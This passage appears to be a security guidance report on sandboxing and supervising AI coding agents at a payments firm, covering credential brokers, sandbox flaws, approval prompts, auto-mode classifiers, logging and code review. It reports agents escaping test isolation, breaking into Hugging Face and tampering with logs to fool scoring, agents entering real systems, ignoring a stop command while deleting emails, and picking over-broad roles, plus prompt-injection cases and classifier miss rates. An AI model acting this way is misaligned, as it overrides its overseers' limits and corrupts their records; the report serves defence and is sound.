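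AIR's chief technology officer, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had told his company that it needed time to develop a patch and didn't yet know how. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. Two months earlier, Vercel had announced a $1 million challenge to hackers that covered the network controls as well as the microVM. AIR has an interest in alarming companies about agents. It found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule this out. Until Vercel releases a patch, its customers can keep their allowlists short and block all traffic when a sandbox handles sensitive data.

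### Credentials that the code never holds

Network limits can fail, so the firm also starts every sandbox without credentials to reduce what a failure would expose. This matters even on machines where nobody expects an agent to handle secrets. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a poisoned package whose installation script looked for a coding agent already on the computer and told it to search for passwords and keys.

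When a task does need a credential, the credential should cover only that task. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports a Zenity Labs finding that a single prompt could make an agent on Amazon's service reveal its temporary credentials. The default permissions were so broad that these credentials also gave access to other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and users' conversations. Amazon closed the route to the credentials by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September.

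Those credentials were temporary, but that didn't prevent the damage. A short lifetime helps if a thief finds an old credential in a log or a backup, but an attacker's script can use a fresh one within seconds. The firm should still set short lifetimes, since they take little effort once software issues the credentials automatically.

A credential broker keeps the secret out of the sandbox. It runs outside, holds the real credential and adds it to requests that pass its checks. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, code in a Docker sandbox has access only to a placeholder. Brokers differ in how much they check before adding the credential.

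| Product | What the sandbox holds | What the broker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | A placeholder | Whether the request matches a declared service |
| Agenta, a platform for building agents | A placeholder | The destination's name |
| Vercel Sandbox | Nothing | The destination's name and, if the customer wishes, the exact operation |
| Claude Code on the web, for Git | A limited credential that works only with the broker | The credential, the repository and the branch |

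Agenta's *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes* explains that a prompt injection could previously make an agent print its environment variables, including the key. Now the agent can print only the placeholder, and a request to any other site also carries only the placeholder.

A broker stops code from copying a credential but not from using it. If the credential allows deletions, a hijacked agent can request one through the broker, and the request will look normal. The Git broker in the table has the best checks because it examines the operation. It pushes only to the branch set for the session, so an agent can't overwrite the main branch. The payments firm's coding agent should get its branch access this way. The firm should also search its settings for exceptions, because a Docker kit (a package of settings for running an agent) can opt out of the placeholder and receive the real sign-in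 token.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A broker also has to send the secret to the right place. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that Docker's broker sometimes didn't. Endor Labs' report on the flaw, *CVE-2026-136998*, describes how a kit that a developer had approved once could send her real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker.

The kit lists the services an agent uses and the domains that can receive each service's key. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded those domains, but in later runs it checked only that she had approved the service. If the kit's publisher, or someone who had taken over the publisher's account, released an update with a different domain, the broker sent the real key there without asking her.

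The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing BleepingComputer, reports in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that the flaw was introduced in version 0.43.0 and affected 13 built-in services that shared the same code. Docker's log recorded that it had allowed the connection, but not that it had added a key. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The broker now checks the destination approved for each credential, and treats an approval without a recorded destination as missing.

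PCQuest notes that Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test credential and that the findings don't confirm that attackers have used it widely. But a company that ran an affected version with third-party kits can't tell from Docker's log whether a key leaked, so it should replace the keys as well as install the update, and check its bills and repositories for unexplained activity.

As in the Codex flaw that Check Point found, the software recorded the developer's approval but didn't check whether the approved item had since changed. The payments firm can reduce this risk by pinning each kit to an exact version, as it does for model files, and requiring new approval for every update.

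### Agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a series of automatic jobs that test and assemble software after someone changes it. Some organisations now run agents in these pipelines, for instance to review pull requests, which are proposed changes with written descriptions. Anyone can open a pull request on a public project. The pipeline often holds passwords for publishing the software or updating live systems, and usually nobody is watching while it runs.

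An agent in that position can read strangers' text, reach secrets and communicate with the outside, a combination that Meta says no unsupervised agent should have. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) reports that Microsoft showed in June 2026 how instructions hidden in GitHub pull requests can make such agents leak secrets. An attacker needs only an account and a plausible bug fix to submit such a pull request.

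Strangers submit pull requests to the payments firm's open-source library. If the firm wants an agent to review them, it can split the work so that no single job has all three properties.

| Job | What it reads | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, by the agent | The pull request and the public source code | None for the code it runs; the agent program reaches the model through a broker | None |
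| Posting, by a short script without a model | The text of the review | The code-hosting site | Permission to comment on that one pull request |
| Release, without an agent | Code that a person has reviewed and merged | The release server | The firm's publishing credentials, for one release |

The review job may read only public files, because its output becomes a public comment. If it could read the firm's private code, a stranger could instruct the agent to quote that code in its review, and blocking network access would not prevent this. The jobs also can't share saved build files. Under the minimum rule, anything the review job leaves behind has the trust level of the pull request, and a later release job that reused it would run a stranger's material with the firm's passwords present.

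This arrangement is somewhat less convenient because the agent can't fix a problem and publish the result in one run, but the trade-off is reasonable for a library that handles payments.

Text from inside the company can be risky too. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company chat, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. The team added a marker to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the text. An agent that reads company messages while holding company secrets needs the same separation as one that reads pull requests.

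### The policy for the analysts' tool

The analysts' generated Python runs in a microVM with no network access. Most of the policy covers the programs around it, because they do have network connections and credentials.

| Component | What it may contact | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Generated Python, in its microVM | Nothing, and it has no name lookups | None |
| The application that analysts use | The model server, the read-only copy of the transaction records, the credential broker | An identity that the broker recognises |
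| The model server | Nothing; it only answers the application | None |
| The credential broker | The login system of the read-only copy | The right to create read-only logins there |
| The job that builds the package snapshot | The internal mirror | A login that permits downloads only |

When an analyst asks which merchants had the most refunds last week, the parts work together as follows:

1. The analyst picks the dates and the group of merchants from a form and types the question.
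2. The application asks the broker for a database login. The broker checks that this analyst may see these merchants, and issues a login that covers only their records and expires after five minutes.
3. The application runs a query that one of the firm's developers wrote, saves the result as a file without full card numbers, and cancels the login.
4. The model receives the question, the names of the columns and a few invented sample rows, and writes the Python.
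5. The host starts a microVM with the file attached as read-only. The code runs, the host collects the result table, and then it deletes the microVM.

The third step uses a prepared query because a query written by the model would also be generated code and would run with the application's credential. This makes the tool less flexible, and analysts will ask for more columns, which a developer can add one at a time. The model never receives the real records, so an instruction in a payment's subject line can't reach it.

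Someone will eventually ask for the generated code to have a network connection, perhaps to convert refunds into euros at the current exchange rate. The application can instead download a table of rates once a day from one approved address and attach it as a second file, so the code has the rates but still cannot send anything out.

Before the tool goes live, the security staff run a test program inside a microVM. It tries a name lookup, a direct connection, a ping and a request to the internal address from which many cloud machines get their credentials. The firm runs a listener that logs anything that arrives, as Red Hat did in its experiments. The staff repeat the test after every update and restart. If the listener logs anything, they take the tool offline until they find how the traffic got out.

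## Supervising agents in use: approvals, logs and incidents

Before an agent starts work, the payments firm's limits on files, networks and credentials settle most questions about what it may do. A few questions come up only while it runs, such as whether the coding agent may delete a branch that colleagues also use. The limits can also fail without anyone noticing. The firm therefore has to decide who approves which actions, what to record, and how to check whether the sandbox still works.

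### How carefully people read approval prompts

Claude Code originally protected users by asking for approval before every command, file change and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read the plans more closely. They probably rejected some safe plans simply because they didn't like them.

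Anthropic also tested attention directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product.

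*Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, reports that participants became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. It therefore warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative. For example, a prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do anything.

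Better wording can't fix every approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action alone may not contain the information needed to judge it. At a payments firm, reading a customer list, compressing a file and sending an email are all ordinary steps, and a person who sees only the prompt for the email can't tell that the three together leak customer data.

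### How automatic approval works

An automatic approver hands these decisions to a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that sorts the agent's actions as follows:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead at once.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead unchecked, because version control can undo them.
3. A classifier, itself a language model, examines everything else. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, and reasons at length only about actions that the quick check has flagged.
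4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and asks a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't mislead the classifier with its explanations, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. A separate check scans incoming material for such instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

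In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, hence the claim that auto mode catches about 83%. That second test had only 52 cases, about nine of which the system missed, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Claude Opus 5 made the same mistake as an agent when it took an earlier clean-up request as permission to delete 120 jobs.

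An outside test produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the risky actions that followed. Edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks, made up 36.8% of all state-changing actions. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose hard cases. A firm whose developers give vague instructions should expect results between the two.

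### What the figures imply for 100 risky actions

The table applies each measured rate to 100 risky actions. Except for the last row, the figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

| Who checks the action | Stopped | Go ahead | What the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who approves 93% of everything | 7 | 93 | All prompts, most of them harmless |
| A paid tester | 14 | 86 | One dangerous command per tester |
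| A paid tester after 50 prompts | 5 | 95 | The same study |
| Auto mode, same commands as the testers | 89 | 11 | The same study |
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 83 | 17 | 52 cases |
| Auto mode, deliberately vague tasks | 19 | 81 | The test by Ji and colleagues |

The first row is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether users approve risky commands as readily as harmless ones. The study of testers suggests the difference in approval rates is small.

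Automatic approval isn't a security boundary, even if it catches 83% of risky actions. If a firm's agents attempted one risky action a week, about nine would get through in a year. The false alarms are tolerable, though. If 100 of 10,000 actions were risky, auto mode would stop 83 of them and about 40 harmless ones.

In 2025, Anthropic measured an 84% fall in permission prompts among its own staff when they used Claude Code's sandbox. With fewer prompts, a firm can reserve people's attention for actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. The figure doesn't measure how many risky actions the sandbox stops, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

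### People and automatic checks together

Adding human review to an automatic check may catch few extra dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both auto mode and the testers. The testers caught only six that auto mode had missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model approved safe actions and referred doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven, but people blocked only 53.9% of them.

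A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group did worst, blocking 97 of 245 excessive actions, or about 40%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They still felt as much in control as the others. Yan's study was a simulation in which nobody could lose money, and it recruited some of the third group separately. The result is still evidence against letting employees write their own rules, and it suggests that the firm should set as many rules as it can to "never" or "allow".

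### Approving steps, interrupting and automatic checks

According to Anthropic, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. They let it work and step in when it goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that top users let the agent run for more than forty minutes at a time.

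| Method | Works well when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Prompts are rare and the person understands the effect | There are dozens of prompts, or the command hides what it does |
| Interrupting an agent that drifts | The person is watching and the work can be undone | The harm takes one command, or several agents run at once |
| Automatic approval | The instruction is precise and the sandbox limits the damage | The instruction is vague, or the harm comes from an edit that nobody checks |

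Interrupting an agent also requires a stop control that works. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The stop button at the payments firm therefore shuts down the virtual machine and cancels the session's credentials from outside, instead of asking the model to stop.

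*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. It argues that a guard that sends reviewers hundreds of questions provides more oversight than one that sends five, but leads to a worse outcome because the reviewer has stopped reading by the time the dangerous request arrives. The payments firm should therefore use automatic approval inside the virtual machine, where a mistake does little damage, and send only a short list of decisions to people.

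| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Any command inside the virtual machine that uses only the workspace | The automatic check |
| Sending secrets or customer records outside | Nobody; the firm always refuses |
| Changing the agent's permissions or switching off the sandbox | Nobody during a session; a person makes the change by hand |
| Changing live payment systems or their data | The developer and a second colleague |
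| Deleting something shared, or something without a backup | The owner of the item |
| Publishing anything or messaging anyone outside the firm | The developer |
| Contacting a new outside address | Security staff |

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. In its auto mode, the classifier should never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside party. Users can still do these things by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves, so the firm using the tool enforces its own refusals at the proxy and the credential broker.

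Each approval prompt should describe the effect in ordinary words, for example "Delete three shared branches, one containing a colleague's unmerged work. This cannot be undone." *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests telling the user whether she can reverse the action. For a longer task, the firm can ask the user to approve a plan before the work begins, since users seem to read plans.

### Why approvals should expire

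NVIDIA says that an agent program should never store an approval, and the firm's file policy already follows this rule. Stored approvals add up quickly in Claude Code. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is practically the same as allowing everything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

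A stored approval usually covers a name, and what that name refers to can change, as in the Codex and Docker flaws. The agent can also rewrite a script between two runs of the same command, and the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one that runs. Each of the firm's approvals is therefore valid for only one use, and the agent program uses hashes to check that the command and any script it calls have not changed since the person approved them.

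If a developer sees more than a few approval prompts a day, the security staff should change the policy, because she will soon stop reading the prompts.

### What to log

An attack can succeed without breaking any rule. Anthropic points out that if a document containing malicious instructions leads an agent to send data through a permitted service, the service's log shows only a successful, authorised request. An investigator therefore needs to know what the agent read before it made the request.

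| Record | Where the firm collects it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and the agent program, the permission mode and the active safeguards | Agent program, at the start of the session |
| Everything that entered the context, with its source and a copy of outside text | Agent program |
| Every command, and who or what approved it | Agent program and virtual machine |
| Every connection, allowed or refused, with the amount of data sent | Proxy on the host |
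| Every use of a credential, with the account and the operation | Credential broker |
| Every file written, with its hash and the session's trust level | Host |

The copies matter because a web page or bug report may change after the agent reads it. The line about safeguards matches questions for investigators in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, including which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

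The laptop's monitoring software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and logs that administrators fetch afterwards come too late to stop anything. The firm can have its virtual machines send each event to a separate server as it happens, through a channel that can add records but not change or delete them. Hostile code that takes over a virtual machine can still stop sending events or send false ones. The proxy, the broker and the host keep recording from outside, so a session that stops sending events while its connections continue should raise an alarm.

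The logs will contain source code, customer data and perhaps passwords, so only a few people should be able to read them, and the firm should delete them after a fixed period. An agent that helps staff search the logs reads whatever an attacker wrote there, so it should have no network access or credentials of its own.

Collecting records doesn't mean that anyone acts on them. In TechRadar's opinion piece on sandbox scores, Coder's chief executive calls for automatic shutdown as the first response, with a person on site as backup, because nothing else is fast enough. For a small set of events, such as an attempt to use a planted secret, the payments firm can stop the session first and investigate afterwards, since a false alarm takes up an hour of one developer's time.

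### Testing the boundary on a schedule

The analysts' tool already has a test program that tries a few forbidden connections. The coding agent's boundary is more complicated, but a weekly test can cover it in five steps.

1. Security staff plant dummy secrets: a fake cloud key in the laptop's key folder, where the agent must not read, and another in the workspace, where it may read but from which nothing should leave. Each contains a unique string and gives access to nothing. The firm's login system raises an alarm if anybody tries to use one.
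2. A script starts in an ordinary session's virtual machine. It tries to read the forbidden key, change the protected files, contact a list of forbidden destinations, and upload a dummy file to an approved address under a different account.
3. The script also tries some things that should work, such as downloading a package from the mirror. Otherwise a broken script would look like a perfect boundary.
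4. The firm's listener reports anything that arrived, and staff search the outgoing traffic and the logs for the unique strings.
5. Staff check which refusals produced an alert and how many minutes passed before a person saw it.

A script tests the sandbox better than the agent does, because a model might refuse to try a forbidden action and so leave a hole undetected. The firm can test the model's behaviour separately. The script should also run after every update or restart, since Docker's sandbox once lost a network rule when it restarted.

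The test covers only routes that somebody thought of, so the dummy secrets stay in place between tests. An attacker who finds an unknown way out and takes a dummy key along with the real files will set off the login alarm when trying to use it. A careful attacker may never try the key, or may recognise it as a trap.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran internal tests of how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used an internal package service to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't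 trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

The tasks contributed to this. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents involved already had an answer that the real scoring program would have accepted, but believed that they needed more. A payments firm's agent may also look for routes that nobody intended if its task is impossible and it has no acceptable way to report failure, so the firm should set a time limit for each task and tell developers to accept "I could not do this" as a result.

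OpenAI also had warnings. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call linked it to the test but advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the package service down. The security team removed credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and let the tests resume on 7 July.
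- On 8 July, agents found another way out. They entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, a new alert led to the investigation that uncovered all this.

The alert of 27 June came 22 days before that investigation, and the people who led the response in early July didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. Repairing the known fault and restarting was reasonable if the fault was the whole problem, but nobody had established that it was.

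Two outside organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which states that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Greenblatt's summary (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and says they tried to tamper with logs to trick the scoring program. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the review period, 7 to 13 July. The events of May and June, and the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own network, fall outside that period and are known mainly from OpenAI's account.

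OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model that drove the attack and delayed some training runs. It says it is isolating its sandboxes further, restricting internet access, running regular automated tests of its defences, spending more on software that monitors the models' reasoning, and centralising its response to incidents.

In Anthropic's case, Claude models entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. A model in such a test can't be relied on to notice that its targets are real, so the network has to block its access to them. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The affected runs averaged nearly two such actions each, which is a reason to stop a session at the first one.

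These were tests and training runs, and several of their conditions don't apply in an office. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability, the tasks called for breaking into software, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company says the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, though nobody can replay the incident to check. The rates therefore can't predict how often the payments firm's coding agent will misbehave.

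The incidents are better evidence about boundaries. The firm also has a package mirror on its allowlist, staff who must judge ambiguous alerts, and settings that someone can get wrong. Coder's chief executive argues that the July incident would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox. That may be true, but the package service also had flaws nobody had reported. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

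Three actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic are closer to ordinary work. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude was about to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed running jobs. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. None of these involved an attacker or an attempt to cheat, and any of them could happen at a payments firm in a normal week.

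### When to lower a trust level

Any employee may lower a trust level immediately, without giving proof. Raising it again requires approval from a member of the security staff and one other person, neither of whom asked for the work. The delay annoys developers, but losing some time to an unnecessary restriction is less serious than the loss of customer data that can follow if a level is wrongly restored.

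| Event | What drops | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a refusal and tries to get the same effect another way | The session, to closed sandbox | Security staff read the log; the developer starts a new session |
| Code gets past a boundary, or someone uses a planted secret | The session stops; everything it produced goes to display only | Staff know the cause and the boundary test passes |
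| The model or agent program changes | Sessions that use the new version, to closed sandbox | The fixed test tasks and the boundary test |
| The firm adds a tool or connector | Sessions that use it, to closed sandbox with invented data | Staff have listed what it can do and what it can contact |
| Another company reports a flaw in a product the firm uses | Nothing if staff can test it within a day; otherwise the affected sessions | A fix, or a test showing that the flaw doesn't apply |

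The first rule needs some judgement. Developers design agents to look for alternatives after a refusal, and *APPA* showed how much work a suggested alternative can save. If an agent is blocked from publishing a report, saving it in the workspace is a sensible alternative, but publishing it somewhere else is an attempt to do what was forbidden.

Updates can change the approval system. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that, from version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, so a firm that relies on manual prompts could lose them through an ordinary update. Administrators can set the starting mode centrally. The payments firm does this, keeps the old version running while it tests the new one, and drops its sessions to closed sandbox only if the provider withdraws the old version before the tests are finished. The analysts'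 open-weight model changes only when the firm installs new files, which go through the model registry and the same tests.

New tools need more than one check. Staff can read a local tool's code and pin its version, but they can't do either with a remote tool. Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first. The firm also repeats its check on each remote tool every month, and keeps these tools out of any session that holds a credential for live systems.

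Suppose that on a Tuesday morning somebody outside the firm tries to log in with the fake cloud key from a developer's workspace.

1. The alarm shuts down every session that had access to the file and cancels the sessions' credentials. Nobody has to approve this.
2. The person on duty searches the logs for the key's unique string. One session had read a public bug report and then contacted the package mirror, although the agent program should have withdrawn that connection. The mirror, which should have had no route to the internet, had gained one in an update the previous evening.
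3. Everything that the session wrote goes back to display only. A colleague had merged one of its patches an hour earlier, so the firm returns to the previous version of that software until someone has examined the patch again.
4. The fault lies in the mirror and the agent program, so it could affect any developer. All coding-agent sessions drop to closed sandbox, and the mirror goes offline.
5. The analysts' tool keeps running because its microVMs have no connection to the mirror. The job that builds its package snapshot does use the mirror, so the tool goes back to the last snapshot from before the update. The fraud classifier uses neither and stays at closed sandbox as before.

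By the afternoon, staff have removed the mirror's route to the internet. They haven't restored scoped access because they don't yet know why the agent program kept the connection open after the session had read a stranger's text.

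## Reviewing and merging model-written code

Before the payments firm withdrew the patch on that Tuesday, a colleague had reviewed it, seen nothing wrong and merged it into the main copy of the source code, from which the firm builds its software. The patch then ran with the payment application's usual permissions. The proxy and the credential broker restrict an agent's session but not the payment application, so the firm's last easy chance to stop a bad change comes just before the merge.

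Review has to establish that the code works, that the change does only what the developer asked, and that it withstands hostile input. Evidence for the last two has to come from outside the agent. At least one employee also has to understand the change well enough to repair it at short notice. The analysts' generated Python normally needs no review, because each program runs once in its microVM and is then discarded. If an analyst wants to keep a program and run it regularly, it should go through the same review as any other patch.

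### How often generated code is insecure

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test that the security company has run on more than 150 language models. It has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. Each task can be solved securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's scanner checks the resulting code for the flaw. The table compares the spring results with those in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July.

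| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Secure in spring | Secure in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Type text into a form that the database then runs as a command | 82% | 83% |
| Weak cryptography | Break the protection on stored or transmitted data | 86% | 87% |
| Cross-site scripting | Enter text that runs as a program in other users' browsers | 15% | 15% |
| Log injection | Enter text that creates false entries in a log | 13% | 12% |

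Veracode's explanation for the gap is that a model can avoid SQL injection and weak cryptography by recognising a familiar pattern, but to avoid the other two flaws it has to follow a user's text through the program to where it does harm. Those two flaws matter at the payments firm because strangers write the subject lines of payments, and investigators rely on the logs after an incident.

The average across all tasks was 56%, one point higher than in the 2025 report. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the accompanying press release, gives 63% for Python and 30% for Java. Models built for coding did no better than general ones.

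The 56% headline figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. The four flaws each account for a quarter of the tasks, and their July rates average 49%. The averages for coding models (51%) and general models (52%) are also lower, so the headline figure probably covers a different set of models. The rates for individual flaws differ from each other by much more than this discrepancy.

Veracode sells code scanners, used its own scanner to judge the results, and recommends its products in the press release. It tested models on their own, without the tools and checks used with an agent. Scanning one short function also can't show whether the rest of an application would have cleaned the input first. The figures are therefore more useful for deciding which flaws to look for than for predicting how many will reach customers.

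*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder and more realistic task, in which the model has to write a whole backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in 14 programming frameworks. It runs each backend, tests its functions and then attacks it, so the results don't depend on a scanner. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) added 40 scenarios and reported the scores of newer models on both sets of scenarios.

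| Test | Model | Works | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, as run for *AutoBaxBuilder* | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% |
| The 40 added scenarios | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% |
| The ten hardest of those | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 25% |
| Features in real projects, from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* | GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| The same | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% |

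In the BaxBench rows, a backend counts as secure only if it also works. The Endor Labs rows date from April 2026. Endor Labs, like Veracode, sells security products, but its results are still informative because it tested the same model in two agent programs. Cursor produced far more working code than Codex, but their security scores were almost the same. A firm that chooses an agent because it produces more working code may therefore get more features that pass their tests but can still be attacked.

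BaxBench scores vary with the set-up. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on BaxBench through a very simple agent, and only 57.9% of its backends worked, a smaller share than the much older Claude 4.5 Sonnet achieved. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used two Python frameworks, FastAPI in two runs and Flask in a third. In one of the FastAPI runs, 26 of 28 backends worked, and 17 of those resisted the attacks.

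The same paper tested whether guidance helps. When software supplied the model with relevant security requirements, the secure share of working backends rose from 65% to 86% (18 of 21), but the number of secure working backends rose only from 17 to 18. A prompt written to match the benchmark's own attacks did better, with 23 of 27 working backends secure. Naming the exact danger seems to help more than general advice. At the payments firm, a developer who knows that strangers can write the contents of a field should say so in her request.

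Wang and colleagues studied how agents come to write working but insecure code. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a smaller open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on tasks both had completed successfully. The less secure model was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security requirements and test them effectively. It tended to stop once the functional tests passed. Extra training on planning and testing helped Qwen, but its secure score on features for real projects rose only from 13.3% to 15.3%. Developers shouldn't expect the next model version to make review unnecessary. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* likewise warns that security may improve for some languages and flaws but not others.

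None of these scores compares models with people doing the same tasks, so they can't show that generated code is less secure than a developer's. The closest comparison, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), concerns ordinary faults. It studied a company where the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%, while the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but security flaws could still have gone unnoticed. A page open to cross-site scripting works normally until someone attacks it, so developers would have had no reason to undo the change.

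### The load on reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of that company, a business software maker, asked its developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests within twelve months. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review.

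| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

About half of pull requests got a person's approval without a comment, both before and after. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but the number of silent approvals doubled while the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month. The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. A firm with a smaller gain would have a smaller backlog of the same kind.

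*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use got a formal review by another person. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive accounts cause most of it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

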